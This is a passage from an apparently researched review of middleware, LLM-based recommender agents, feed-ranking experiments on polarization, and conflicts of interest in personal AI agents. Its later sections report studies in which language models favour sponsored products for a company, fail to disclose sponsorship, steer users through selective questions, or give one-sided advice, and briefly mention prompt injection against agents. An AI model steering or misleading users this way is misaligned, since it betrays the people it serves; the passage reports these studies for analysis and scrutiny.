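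In tests on books, films and local businesses, the most advanced version of the program beat the best existing method by an average of 16.6%. Each test list contained the item the user had gone on to choose and nine random ones. On Amazon books, the program ranked the chosen item first 35.1% of the time, compared with 30.7% for the existing method and 10% for a random order. A real platform's list would be harder to rank, because all ten suggestions would be plausible and the right item might not be among them. The program was also good at pushing down ads, but the "ads" were items from a different catalog, such as films in a list of books, which are usually easier to spot than real ads.

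Extensions also have limited reach because they work in desktop browsers, while most people use social media mainly on phones. Platforms' phone apps generally don't let outside software change the feed. Stray and colleagues recruited only people whose social media use was at least 30% on a desktop computer. Kolluri and colleagues see open networks such as Bluesky and Mastodon as better prospects for phones, because re-ranking there can happen on a server.

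The other limit is privacy. Alexandria sends posts from the user's feed to its own server and on to OpenAI's model. Most posts on X are public, but the selection in someone's feed reveals a lot about that person, as do the values they choose. A model running on the user's own computer could replace OpenAI's without sending this data, if it were fast and accurate enough.

### Agents that search beyond the delivered list

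An outside program lacks much of what makes platform recommendations good, above all the records of what millions of other users clicked and bought. Sato (2021), in *Private Recommender Systems*, proposed using the platform's own recommendations instead, since they already condense those records. On Amazon, for example, "Customers who bought this item also bought" summarizes the purchases of many people. The user's program can follow such links from item to item, collect the items it finds and choose among them, without seeing the records. *User-Side Realization* (2024), Sato's doctoral thesis, suggests packaging such a program as a browser add-on.

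Even the most efficient early versions required about five times as much communication with the platform as its ordinary recommendations, according to Sato's *Overhead-free User-side Recommender Systems* (2024). That paper introduced RecCycle, which avoids extra requests by reusing recommendations that the platform has already given the user. All these programs also needed labels for the items. For example, a program can't balance a news feed politically without a label for each article's political leaning, and many sites don't provide one.

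Language models can often supply the missing labels from general knowledge. Sato (2026), in *AgentRecommender*, uses one both to judge the items and to decide where to look next. The user states a requirement in ordinary language, such as an even mix of old and new films. K is the number of items to recommend, and B is the number of extra pages the program may open. When the user visits an item's page, the program does the following:

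1. Start a pool with the K items that the platform recommends on that page.
2. Show the language model the requirement and the names of the items in the pool that it hasn't opened yet. The model picks one.
3. Open that item's page in the background and add the K recommendations found there to the pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program has opened B pages.
5. Show the model the whole pool and have it choose the final K items.

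If the pool contains mostly action films, the model might open a horror film's page, which probably recommends more horror. Each page adds at most K items, so the pool can reach K + B × K. With K = 10 and B = 8, the pool can hold 90 items instead of the platform's 10, although it is usually smaller because recommendations overlap.

Sato tested the program on public datasets of films, musicians and Amazon household products, with 100 users from each. Sato simulated the platform with a standard recommendation model that suggested items similar to the last one each user had chosen.

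| Requirement for a list of ten | Platform's list | iAgent | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five films from before 1990 and five newer ones | 0% of lists | 0% | 68% |
| As many film genres as possible | 5.5 genres | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| As many music genres as possible | 2.5 genres | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Five products under $19.99 and five at or above it | 16% of lists | 16% | 64% |

The film result is impressive in that Sato removed the release years from the titles, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about each film. With 100 users, the margin of error on the 68% is about nine percentage points either way, which is small compared with the gap.

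But iAgent could not have done better than the platform in these tests. It received ten items and had to return all ten, so it could only reorder them, and the tests counted only which items were in the list. The comparison therefore shows the value of a bigger pool but gives little evidence about which program uses its model better. The experiment also lacks a version that opens pages at random, so it doesn't show how much the model's choice of pages contributes.

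Opening just one extra page gave much better results than the platform's list in all four tests. Opening more pages generally helped further, but success with household products leveled off at around 60%. Sato attributes this to the difficulty of guessing a product's price from its name. A program that read prices from the product pages it opened might do better.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the tests measured only whether the lists met the requirement, and ten random films would also cover many genres. Sato expects the items to remain relevant, because each is at most eight links from the starting page, and suggests telling the model to select only related items. But the paper reports no measure of relevance or of whether anyone liked the results.

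The extra searching takes time because the eight rounds must run in sequence, with the model choosing each page based on what it has just found. If a page took half a second to load and the model took one second to answer, eight rounds and the final selection would take 13 seconds. Many people won't wait that long for a list of suggestions, but the delay would be fine for a task that runs in the background.

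It also puts a load on the site, which would have to serve nine pages for every one that a person opened. A few hobbyists would make no difference, but widespread use would give the site a practical reason to block such programs. Sato proposes storing recommendations from the user's ordinary browsing, as RecCycle does, and searching those first. This saves time and requests, but the program then finds only what the platform has recommended on pages the user has already visited, and some of those recommendations will be out of date.

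If the program browses under the user's login, a real platform may count its background visits as signs of the user's interest. A program that opens horror films to balance a list could fill the user's home page with them. The experiment couldn't detect this effect because the simulated platform never updated its recommendations in response to the program's visits.

The method suits shops and video sites best, because each item there usually has a page with its own recommendations. Sato says the program could also start from a personalized list, such as a home page. A post on X or Facebook has fewer recommendations to follow, so an agent there would probably have to search for topics or look through individual accounts.

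## What changing the ranking does to users and public debate

A user who installs a re-ranker sees different posts, but this may not change what they think or feel. Several large field experiments have tested whether it does, and most measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

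### Six months of alternative rankings

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives only reordered posts. One moved up "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and the other also moved down insults and moral outrage. The other three each added one kind of new material: news, posts that challenge party stereotypes, or political posts that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.

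The researchers combined thermometer ratings with answers about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. After putting the answers on a common scale, they calculated:

polarization index = average of (warmth toward own party − warmth toward other party) and (comfort with friends from own party − comfort with friends from other party)

Across the five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the narrowing equals about two and a half years of growth. But the national trend is slow, and the effect is small compared with the differences between individuals. A shift of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the distribution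 to about the 49th percentile. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmly toward their own party, which isn't what most people hope for from a less divisive feed.

The evidence for this small fall is moderate. It is significant at the usual 5% level, but polarization was one of ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect, at least one of ten independent outcomes would still pass that threshold by chance about 40% of the time. The estimates for all five rankings point to lower polarization, but only two are statistically significant: adding news (−0.044) and promoting bridging posts while demoting hostile ones (−0.042). This agreement is weaker support than five independent results would be, because all five rankings are compared with the same control group, and an unusual change in that group would shift every estimate in the same direction.

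The effects on time spent were also small. Participants spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The researchers don't know why X differed. If the result holds up, X's own ranking wasn't maximizing the time these users spent there.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences. The survey asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, a bigger change than the change in polarization. The news ranking (−0.068) and the stereotype ranking (−0.064) accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization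 without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's announcement, adds that the rankings hadn't really gone through user testing.

Users' experience matters more for middleware than for a platform, because users can uninstall a tool they don't enjoy. Adding news reduced polarization the most but also worsened users' experience the most. Promoting bridging posts and demoting hostile ones reduced polarization by nearly as much without significantly worsening the experience, so it seems the better choice for a ranker that people would keep.

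The trial found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other side supports such violence. People did not learn more about current events, even from the ranking designed to teach them. Trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout didn't differ between the groups, so it probably didn't distort the comparison. Still, the results come from people who were willing to keep a research extension installed for months.

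Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The ranking would then reach phones, users who became less polarized would share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking. Middleware with a small share of users would produce little of the last two benefits.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

The five rankings changed many things at once. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in November 2025, tested a single kind of content on X. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes how a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support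 for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment.

The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days and then had a week with or without re-ranking. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed and cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds and raised exposure by 23%. Compared with the control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

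Oddly, removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. Each added post may have had more influence because it agreed with the user's politics, or the similarity may be due to chance.

While scrolling, people with the cleaner feed rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. People with the more hostile feed rated both higher by similar amounts. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that it is unknown whether the change in feelings toward the other party lasts.

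Nearly three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. The earlier version of the paper found no significant change in engagement. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. A platform that adopted such a ranking might therefore lose a little engagement.

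The 2.1 degrees in this experiment is a change in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 degrees that Stray and colleagues found in their six-month trial also includes people's cooling toward their own party. Stray and colleagues compare the two figures and see the beginnings of a replicable result, but their trial warmed people's feelings toward opponents less than that comparison suggests.

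A third experiment used Bluesky's custom feeds, which let the researchers build the whole ranking instead of adjusting a platform's. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed imitated the big platforms' engagement ranking, one showed the newest posts first, and one reduced the influence of extreme accounts and people who post constantly. After the election, users of the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than users of the newest-first feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). They also overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party.

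After the election, people with the toned-down feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. So a feed can be less hostile without being less pleasant, although Bluesky's users lean left and may not be typical. None of the three feeds made much difference to what people posted, liked or shared.

### Why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found nothing

Earlier and better-known experiments had suggested that ranking hardly matters. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users by showing posts in chronological order, limiting reshared posts, or demoting sources that shared the user's politics. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

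One explanation is that the researchers changed the wrong thing. A chronological feed can contain plenty of hostile posts, and so can a feed with more posts from the other party. The results across platforms fit this explanation fairly well:

| Change to the feed | Platform | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | Facebook and Instagram | None detected |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Facebook | None detected |
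| Platform's algorithm switched on or off | X | None detected |
| Hostile political posts moved down | X | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Hostile political posts added | X | Other party rated 2.5 degrees colder |
| Constructive posts or news favored | Facebook, X and Reddit | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

The third row comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In summer 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved political opinions to the right. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching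 it off changed none of these opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to whom people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following these accounts after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off, as the Meta study did, can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had. Middleware probably has a similar problem. Someone who installs a new ranker after years on X still has the follow list that X's algorithm helped build, and that list will shape the results of any ranker that draws on followed accounts.

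The timing of the Meta experiments may also have affected their results. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticizes the chronological-feed study for ignoring emergency changes that Facebook made to its algorithm after the 2020 election. These changes reduced misinformation, so the critique implies that people on the normal feed saw less of it than usual for part of the study. This weakens the study's conclusions about misinformation more clearly than those about polarization.

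### Assigned rankings and chosen ones

In all these experiments, the researchers decided who got which ranking. Random assignment is what makes the results credible as evidence of cause and effect, but it also means that they don't show what would happen if people picked rankers for themselves. The average effect of a market of rankers depends on who picks what:

average effect = (share choosing ranker A × A's effect on those users) + (share choosing ranker B × B's effect on those users) + …

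Suppose 5% of users choose a ranker that demotes hostile posts, 15% choose one that promotes them, and everyone else keeps the platform's ranking. If the effects match those in the experiment on X, average warmth toward the other party would change by 0.05 × 2.11 − 0.15 × 2.48, a fall of about 0.27 degrees. If the shares were reversed, it would rise by about 0.19 degrees. In both cases, the two groups that switched rankers would move further apart, which the average doesn't show.

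Even this calculation assumes that a ranker affects people who choose it as much as it affected people randomly assigned to it. The effect may be smaller, because people who seek out a calm feed may already have muted the worst accounts and have little left to gain, and people who choose a partisan feed may already be as angry as the feed would make them.

There is little direct evidence about which rankings people would choose. Milli and colleagues' test of a ranking based on stated preferences suggests that many people would see less of the other side. An earlier Facebook experiment, cited by Stray and colleagues, came closer to voluntary choice by asking people to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing side. This reduced polarization by about one degree, but people subscribed because researchers asked them to, and no one would make that request in a market.

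MySky, the adjustable feed that Stray helped to introduce in September, now lets Bluesky users choose a more constructive ranking. Their choices will show who wants such a ranking. To learn how having a choice affects polarization, researchers would need to offer a menu of rankers to a random half of a group and compare everyone in the two halves, including people who ignored the menu.

### Would choice deepen division?

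In 2021 the *Journal of Democracy* published an exchange about this problem, following an essay in which Fukuyama argued for middleware. Faris and Donovan (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, supported giving users more control but thought Fukuyama had defined the problem too narrowly. According to the summary by Reisman (2021) in *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media*, they feared that "fragmentation by design" would make a shared public debate harder and increase polarization. They also expected the people who now manipulate platforms to exploit middleware. But they liked the idea of hiring thousands of librarians to run it, and favored small trials before any wholesale change.

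Nathalie Maréchal, then at the watchdog group Ranking Digital Rights, thought that filter bubbles people select for themselves would be just as bad. She also objected to Fukuyama's suggestion that platforms share their advertising revenue with middleware companies, arguing that this would give those companies the same reason to chase engagement. Dipayan Ghosh and Ramesh Srinivasan also blamed the advertising business, and argued that outsourcing moderation would leave the cause of the harm in place. They wanted privacy law, algorithmic transparency and stronger competition.

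Fukuyama conceded much of the prediction. In a panel discussion transcribed in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy* (Hendrix, 2021), he said that a profitable middleware market would inevitably produce a provider that amplified everything Donald Trump said, and that this would reinforce filter bubbles. But he thought that preventing this was not a proper aim of public policy, because American law protects false and hurtful speech. His written reply, *The Future of Platform Power* (Fukuyama, 2021), argued that critics had overlooked "the illegitimacy of using either public or private power" to suppress such content. His target was still the platforms' power. He asked the panel to imagine a platform owned by someone like Rupert Murdoch, because he wanted a remedy that would work whoever owned the platforms.

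The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues gives this concern some support. One company's feed moved political opinions in a consistent direction, and users had no say in how it worked. The experiment doesn't show that anyone at X intended this. The researchers cite earlier work that found Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

Fukuyama's reply to the critics explains why a government shouldn't stop people from choosing a partisan feed, but it offers no reassurance to those who worry mainly about polarization.

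The field experiments suggest that hostile feeds are a bigger risk than the one-sided feeds critics worried about. When the Meta researchers demoted like-minded sources, polarization didn't change, so seeing mostly one's own side may do less harm than the phrase "echo chamber" implies. Adding hostile posts from people's own side did make them colder toward the other party. A conservative or liberal ranker that mostly shows ordinary news and opinion may therefore be fairly harmless, while one that mostly shows contempt for opponents probably isn't. Both would be legal and might find customers. But the experiments lasted only weeks or months, and growing up with a one-sided feed could have effects they wouldn't detect.

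### When the harm falls on someone else

A partisan feed mostly affects the person who chose it, at least at first. Abuse and falsehoods often hurt other people, and improving their own feeds may not help them.

Tracy Chou, a software developer and activist who was heavily harassed on Twitter, built a personal filter called Block Party because Twitter let her block someone who had sent a death threat but gave her no easy way to block everyone who had liked or retweeted it. In *Improving Social Media with Middleware*, Zuckerman and Brickman (2025) find that only harassers lose from the tool. Its users get a more civil experience, advertisers avoid appearing beside abuse, the platform learns who the troublemakers are, and other users may benefit if harassers find the site less welcoming.

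That analysis is convincing for insults, which do most of their damage when the target reads them, but less convincing for other parts of a typical harassment campaign. If strangers send a local councilor hundreds of insults, threaten her, falsely accuse her of theft and post her home address, a filter on her account could hide all of it. That would spare her the insults, but she might miss a threat she should report to the police, unless the filter set threats aside for someone she trusts. Her neighbors would still see the accusation and the address, and she might take longer to find out about either.

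If more people used the same filter, the harm would fall, but by less than the post's audience. If 80% of the site's users installed it, the post would lose 80% of its potential audience, but anyone inclined to turn up at the councilor's house would almost certainly be in the remaining 20%. A fact-checking filter has the same weakness, since the people most likely to believe a false rumor are probably the least likely to install one. To prevent harms of this kind, someone has to be able to remove the post for everyone.

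Fukuyama's group came to accept part of this. By the end of the exchange, it favored a lighter form of middleware that left pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement to the platforms. In the councilor's case, the platform would presumably still handle the threat and perhaps the address. The accusation of theft is harder to classify, but because it concerns a politician, it looks like political content under Fukuyama's division, and middleware would judge it differently for each user. The councilor could sue for defamation, but the rumor would spread long before a court ruled.

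The objection therefore holds if middleware replaces the platform's moderation, but it is much weaker if middleware is added to that moderation, because the councilor is still better off with a filter than without one. Even then, a platform might treat the filter as a reason to do less moderation itself. Maréchal raised a related concern that splitting up curation would also split up the teams that now deal with abuse.

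Some tools harm third parties directly. Zuckerman and Brickman, who advocate middleware, give the example of Grayjay, an app that combines videos from eight platforms in one feed and blocks YouTube's ads. Viewers benefit, but the videos' creators lose their share of the ad revenue. Grayjay's founders think creators would be better off with subscriptions. Zuckerman and Brickman reply that this ignores creators who depend on advertising now. They recommend asking who gains and who loses from each tool before deciding whether platforms should have to work with it.

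### Feeds that a group chooses

Some proposals let a group decide the ranking, to avoid both platform control and the isolation of individual choice. Tournesol, a research project, asks volunteers to compare pairs of YouTube videos and combines their judgments into a community ranking. A browser extension shows the resulting recommendations on YouTube. Each person still decides whether to use the extension, but everyone who does gets recommendations based on the community's judgments.

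*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi et al., 2026), a white paper from Columbia University, collects about thirty ideas for redesigning platforms, three of which concern collective choice. Communities could design and publish feeds that reflect their shared values, much as the more committed feed creators on Bluesky already do. Users could vote each day on a temporary priority for the feed, such as more local news. A feed could also show opinions in proportion to how many users hold them.

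The last idea addresses a real distortion, since a small minority writes a large share of political posts. One way to correct it would be to weight each post:

weight = share of users who hold the opinion ÷ share of posts that express it

If 10% of users hold an extreme view but write 60% of the posts on a subject, each of their posts gets a weight of 10/60, or about 0.17. Posts by the other 90% of users get a weight of 90/40, or 2.25. The extreme view then takes up a tenth of the feed instead of more than half. The toned-down feed in Brady's Bluesky experiment had a similar goal, though it limited the accounts that post the most instead of measuring opinions, so there is some reason to expect people would like the result.

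Measuring users' opinions would be difficult because most users rarely post about politics. The platform would have to survey them or guess their views from their behavior, and those guesses would themselves be sensitive information. Proportional visibility also treats all opinions alike. A false rumor that 30% of users believe would get 30% of the space, while a small group with an unusual but important grievance would get almost none.

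A daily vote gives everyone a common feed, which addresses the worry about fragmentation, but people who lose the vote get a feed they didn't want. Turnout would probably be low for a decision that lasts one day, so a well-organized faction could win often. Cheng and colleagues propose software to detect attempts to manipulate feeds, but a faction isn't cheating if it only persuades its members to vote.

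Community feeds are the easiest of the three to try because they need no agreement beyond the community. They would also protect the councilor a little more than a filter of her own. If her town had a popular local feed, its moderators could keep the accusation out of it, and many of her neighbors would never see it there. But the post would remain on the platform, and she would depend on the moderators taking her side, since a community that believed the rumor could just as easily put it at the top of its feed.

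## Personal agents and whose interests they serve

A personal agent can take over more of a platform's role than a custom feed or browser extension can, so whoever supplies the agent gains much of the influence the platform loses. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue that, unless someone intervenes, these suppliers will be today's platform companies or firms hoping to replace them.

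### The argument for agent advocates

Kapoor and colleagues compare intermediaries in three ways. An intermediary may represent one party, as a lawyer does, or go between two, as a matchmaker does. It may advance the interests of the people it serves or its own. It may only carry what passes between the parties, or it may largely determine what they can do with each other. All three are matters of degree. In this scheme, today's platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves and shape every transaction. eBay, for instance, prohibits users from sharing contact details and looks for attempts to do so, which keeps trade on eBay.

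The next premise is that agents will eventually do most of what people now do online, and that an agent gives its owner more power over its users than a ranking algorithm does. A ranking algorithm works with statistical patterns, and its effect on any one person is usually slight, as the low click rates on targeted ads suggest. An agent that handles someone's email, shopping and finances collects enough detail to influence that person individually. Its users also have less reason to compare products independently, so they are less likely to notice if the agent favors a vendor who pays. Switching agents gets harder over the years because a new one would have to learn everything again.

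Platform companies are well placed to control these agents. They have the users, the data on how people carry out tasks, and the money to buy smaller rivals or undercut them. They have also invested billions in AI and want a return. New companies may not solve this problem, because the ambition to replace a platform gives them a strong reason to copy its business. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues listed OpenAI and xAI among the companies with such ambitions.

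If these premises hold, agents that answer only to their users will need deliberate support. Kapoor and colleagues call them agent advocates, as opposed to platform agents, and would ideally run them on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They ask for three things:

1. Public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. A company that builds an agent on a platform's model is exposed to any change in the platform's strategy.
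2. Open standards. These include credentials that show who answers for an agent, common protocols through which agents can deal with each other, and clearinghouses that watch for fraud and collusion.
3. Competition rules that let users take their data from one agent to another and stop platforms from shutting agents out, an issue in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity.

Kapoor and colleagues also consider the objections that platform agents may never matter much, because agents stay unreliable or websites block them, and that people may find a platform's agent more convenient. They reply that even some risk from platform agents justifies promoting advocates instead. That doesn't answer the objection about convenience, because people who prefer a platform's agent will keep using it however many advocates exist.

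Agent advocates may also be infeasible. Nobody can yet guarantee an agent's loyalty, a company that starts out loyal may change course, and earlier attempts to decentralize the internet have often failed. The reply is that, unlike in those attempts, a small company can build a useful agent without first attracting millions of users. This is a convincing account of how an advocate could get started, but it gives less reason to think the advocate would stay loyal. A successful advocate would have the same intimate knowledge of its users that ties people to a platform agent, so they would find it just as hard to leave if the company changed course. Data portability would help only if the next agent could use what the first had learned.

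Finally, agent advocates do nothing about fraud, lost jobs or agents that collude. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but still call advocates a Pareto improvement on the default, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. That claim is too strong, because platforms would lose revenue, and Kapoor and colleagues also describe a decentralized agent economy as riskier.

### Earlier proposals

The moral case for such agents began with social media feeds. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) proposed "Attention Guardians", agents that would filter what each person sees according to that person's values. It predicted that the major platforms would restrict them and that open networks such as Mastodon would suit them better. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*. Platforms' ranking algorithms learn what a post is like mainly from who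 reacts to it, so they need data on the behavior of enormous numbers of people. This gives platforms a reason to track everyone and to grow as large as possible. A language model can read the post itself and ask users what they want. It could therefore rank well without mass surveillance, and people outside the platforms could run it.

Lazar and colleagues also argue, on grounds of autonomy, that a feed should follow people's considered preferences, meaning what they would pick with better information, more options and more self-control. These may differ from their clicks, which only show what they pick from the options they happen to notice. The same argument holds that users should be able to ask why an item appeared and correct the description of their interests that led to it.

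Practice so far supports part of this. Alexandria's language model rated posts about as well as a single person did. But MySky, the adjustable Bluesky feed, gives predicted engagement half the weight in its score by default, so its designers evidently still find behavioral data useful. Lazar and colleagues also discuss prompt injection, in which text planted in a page gives the agent instructions. They judge the threat serious but not clearly worse than the status quo, which may be true of an agent that only ranks posts but is hard to accept for one that can spend money.

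In *Rise of the Knowmebots*, Whitt (2025) extends the idea from feeds and shops to the systems that banks, employers and governments use to make decisions about people. A "trusted personal AI" could, for example, contest a refused loan. Whitt argues that real agency requires both the ability to act and a legitimate relationship with the person represented. An agent that has the ability but lacks the relationship may be a "double agent", which claims to represent the user while covertly working for someone else. Whitt's remedies are technical links between personal AIs and institutions' systems, and legal duties of care and loyalty.

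### When the supplier becomes a go-between

A company that supplies an assistant can quickly come to serve advertisers as well as users, as OpenAI has. In January 2026, after reports that OpenAI's models might favor sponsored content, an executive promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026). Ads began in the United States the next month, for adults on the free and low-cost plans.

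OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads are labeled and separate from answers, and that advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads, though users can switch off personalization. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that by October, a language model was interpreting users' intentions across several messages and running the ad auctions.

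ChatGPT's ad business has grown fast. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers in October, up from 20,000 in late August. Annualized ad revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, had reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though that figure may partly reflect the holiday spike.

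Commissions have had a less steady start. When OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT, it planned to charge merchants a small fee on each sale, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). The fee was 4% for Shopify merchants, according to Lagonsin's *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout* (2026). OpenAI later closed the checkout and told merchants it would concentrate on "product discovery", according to a statement quoted by The Keyword.

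In November 2026, OpenAI returned to purchases with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its "Dots" agents choose and buy things. Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) reports that the launch was limited to some American Pro subscribers. OpenAI takes no cut for now, according to Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026). OpenAI also supplies businesses with agents that answer customers' questions (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative*, 2026).

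OpenAI therefore provides agents to both buyers and sellers, and sells advertising to the sellers. In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, it is becoming a go-between. This does not show that ChatGPT's answers favor advertisers, and the Pro plan, whose subscribers got the Wallet first, had no ads when OpenAI set out its policy. But OpenAI interprets what users want and now earns money from businesses that want to reach them, and users depend on its promise to keep those two roles separate.

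### How easily assistants can be steered

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when a company's interests conflict with a user's. They had 23 models recommend one of two flights on behalf of a fictional company. The company's instructions encouraged but didn't require the models to favor certain airlines, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

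A model that usually chose the cheaper flight wasn't necessarily open about sponsorship. In one test, Claude 4.5 Opus failed 98% of the time to say that a recommendation was sponsored, and GPT-5.1 failed 89% of the time. The companies have since released newer models. Wu and colleagues also wrote the instructions themselves, so the figures show how easily a company could steer an assistant, but not whether any company does.

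Users may be able to defend themselves with a short request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated experiments of this kind on twelve models and found that a request of about twenty words removed the effect of sponsorship in all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful. This defense also depends on users suspecting that they need it.

An assistant can steer people through the questions it asks, even if it favors no seller when it makes its final choice. Suppose a laptop maker known for long battery life pays for promotion. The assistant asks how much battery life matters but never asks about weight, which this user cares about more. It then recommends the best laptop given the answers, so an auditor who checks only that last step finds nothing wrong. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) presents a synthetic test for this problem, in which only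 the questions change and the final recommender receives no information about sponsors.

An assistant can also be biased without anyone paying for it. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that language models have stable preferences among brands and institutions, with GPT and Gemini strongly favoring the United States. In the word-association tests in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models paired positive attributes with their own names, companies and CEOs far more than with those of competitors. This makes it plausible that an assistant would recommend its maker's products too, but word associations are only weak evidence of how it would affect what people buy.

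*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gives an example of one-sided advice that would be hard for a user to detect. When forced to choose between two ways of designing an API, REST and GraphQL, the model Qwen3.8-27B picked REST. It wrote a flawless argument for GraphQL when a user who leaned that way asked for one, but made a case for REST when the user asked for help deciding. The standard industry test for one-sidedness would miss this because it consists of asking a model to argue each side.

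### Paid content in the tools an agent calls

Even an agent that serves its user's interests may pass on ads that someone else has inserted. Agents call outside services, such as product searches, through standards like the Model Context Protocol, and the results go straight into the model's input. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible services in November and found evidence of ads in only 579.

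Where ads did appear, disclosure was poor. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and about 65% of the links hid their destination. Changing a query from a general question to one about buying changed many of the ads, but not how each tool disclosed them. An ordinary ad blocker would barely help, because the leading blocklist recognized only 4.5% of the links. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that every paid item carry standard fields for the advertiser, the reason the item was selected and the link's destination. The user's software could then display these even if the agent's answer left them out.

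### Duties, subscriptions and tests

One remedy is to give companies that supply agents a fiduciary duty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers already meet the moral conditions for such a duty. Developers control matters central to users' welfare, users can't protect themselves against developers' choices, and users rely on the assistant more as they share more with it. Lange's decisive claim is that developers design assistants to appear to act for the user, which amounts to a promise to do so, even if the terms of service disclaim it. Lange derives duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candor.

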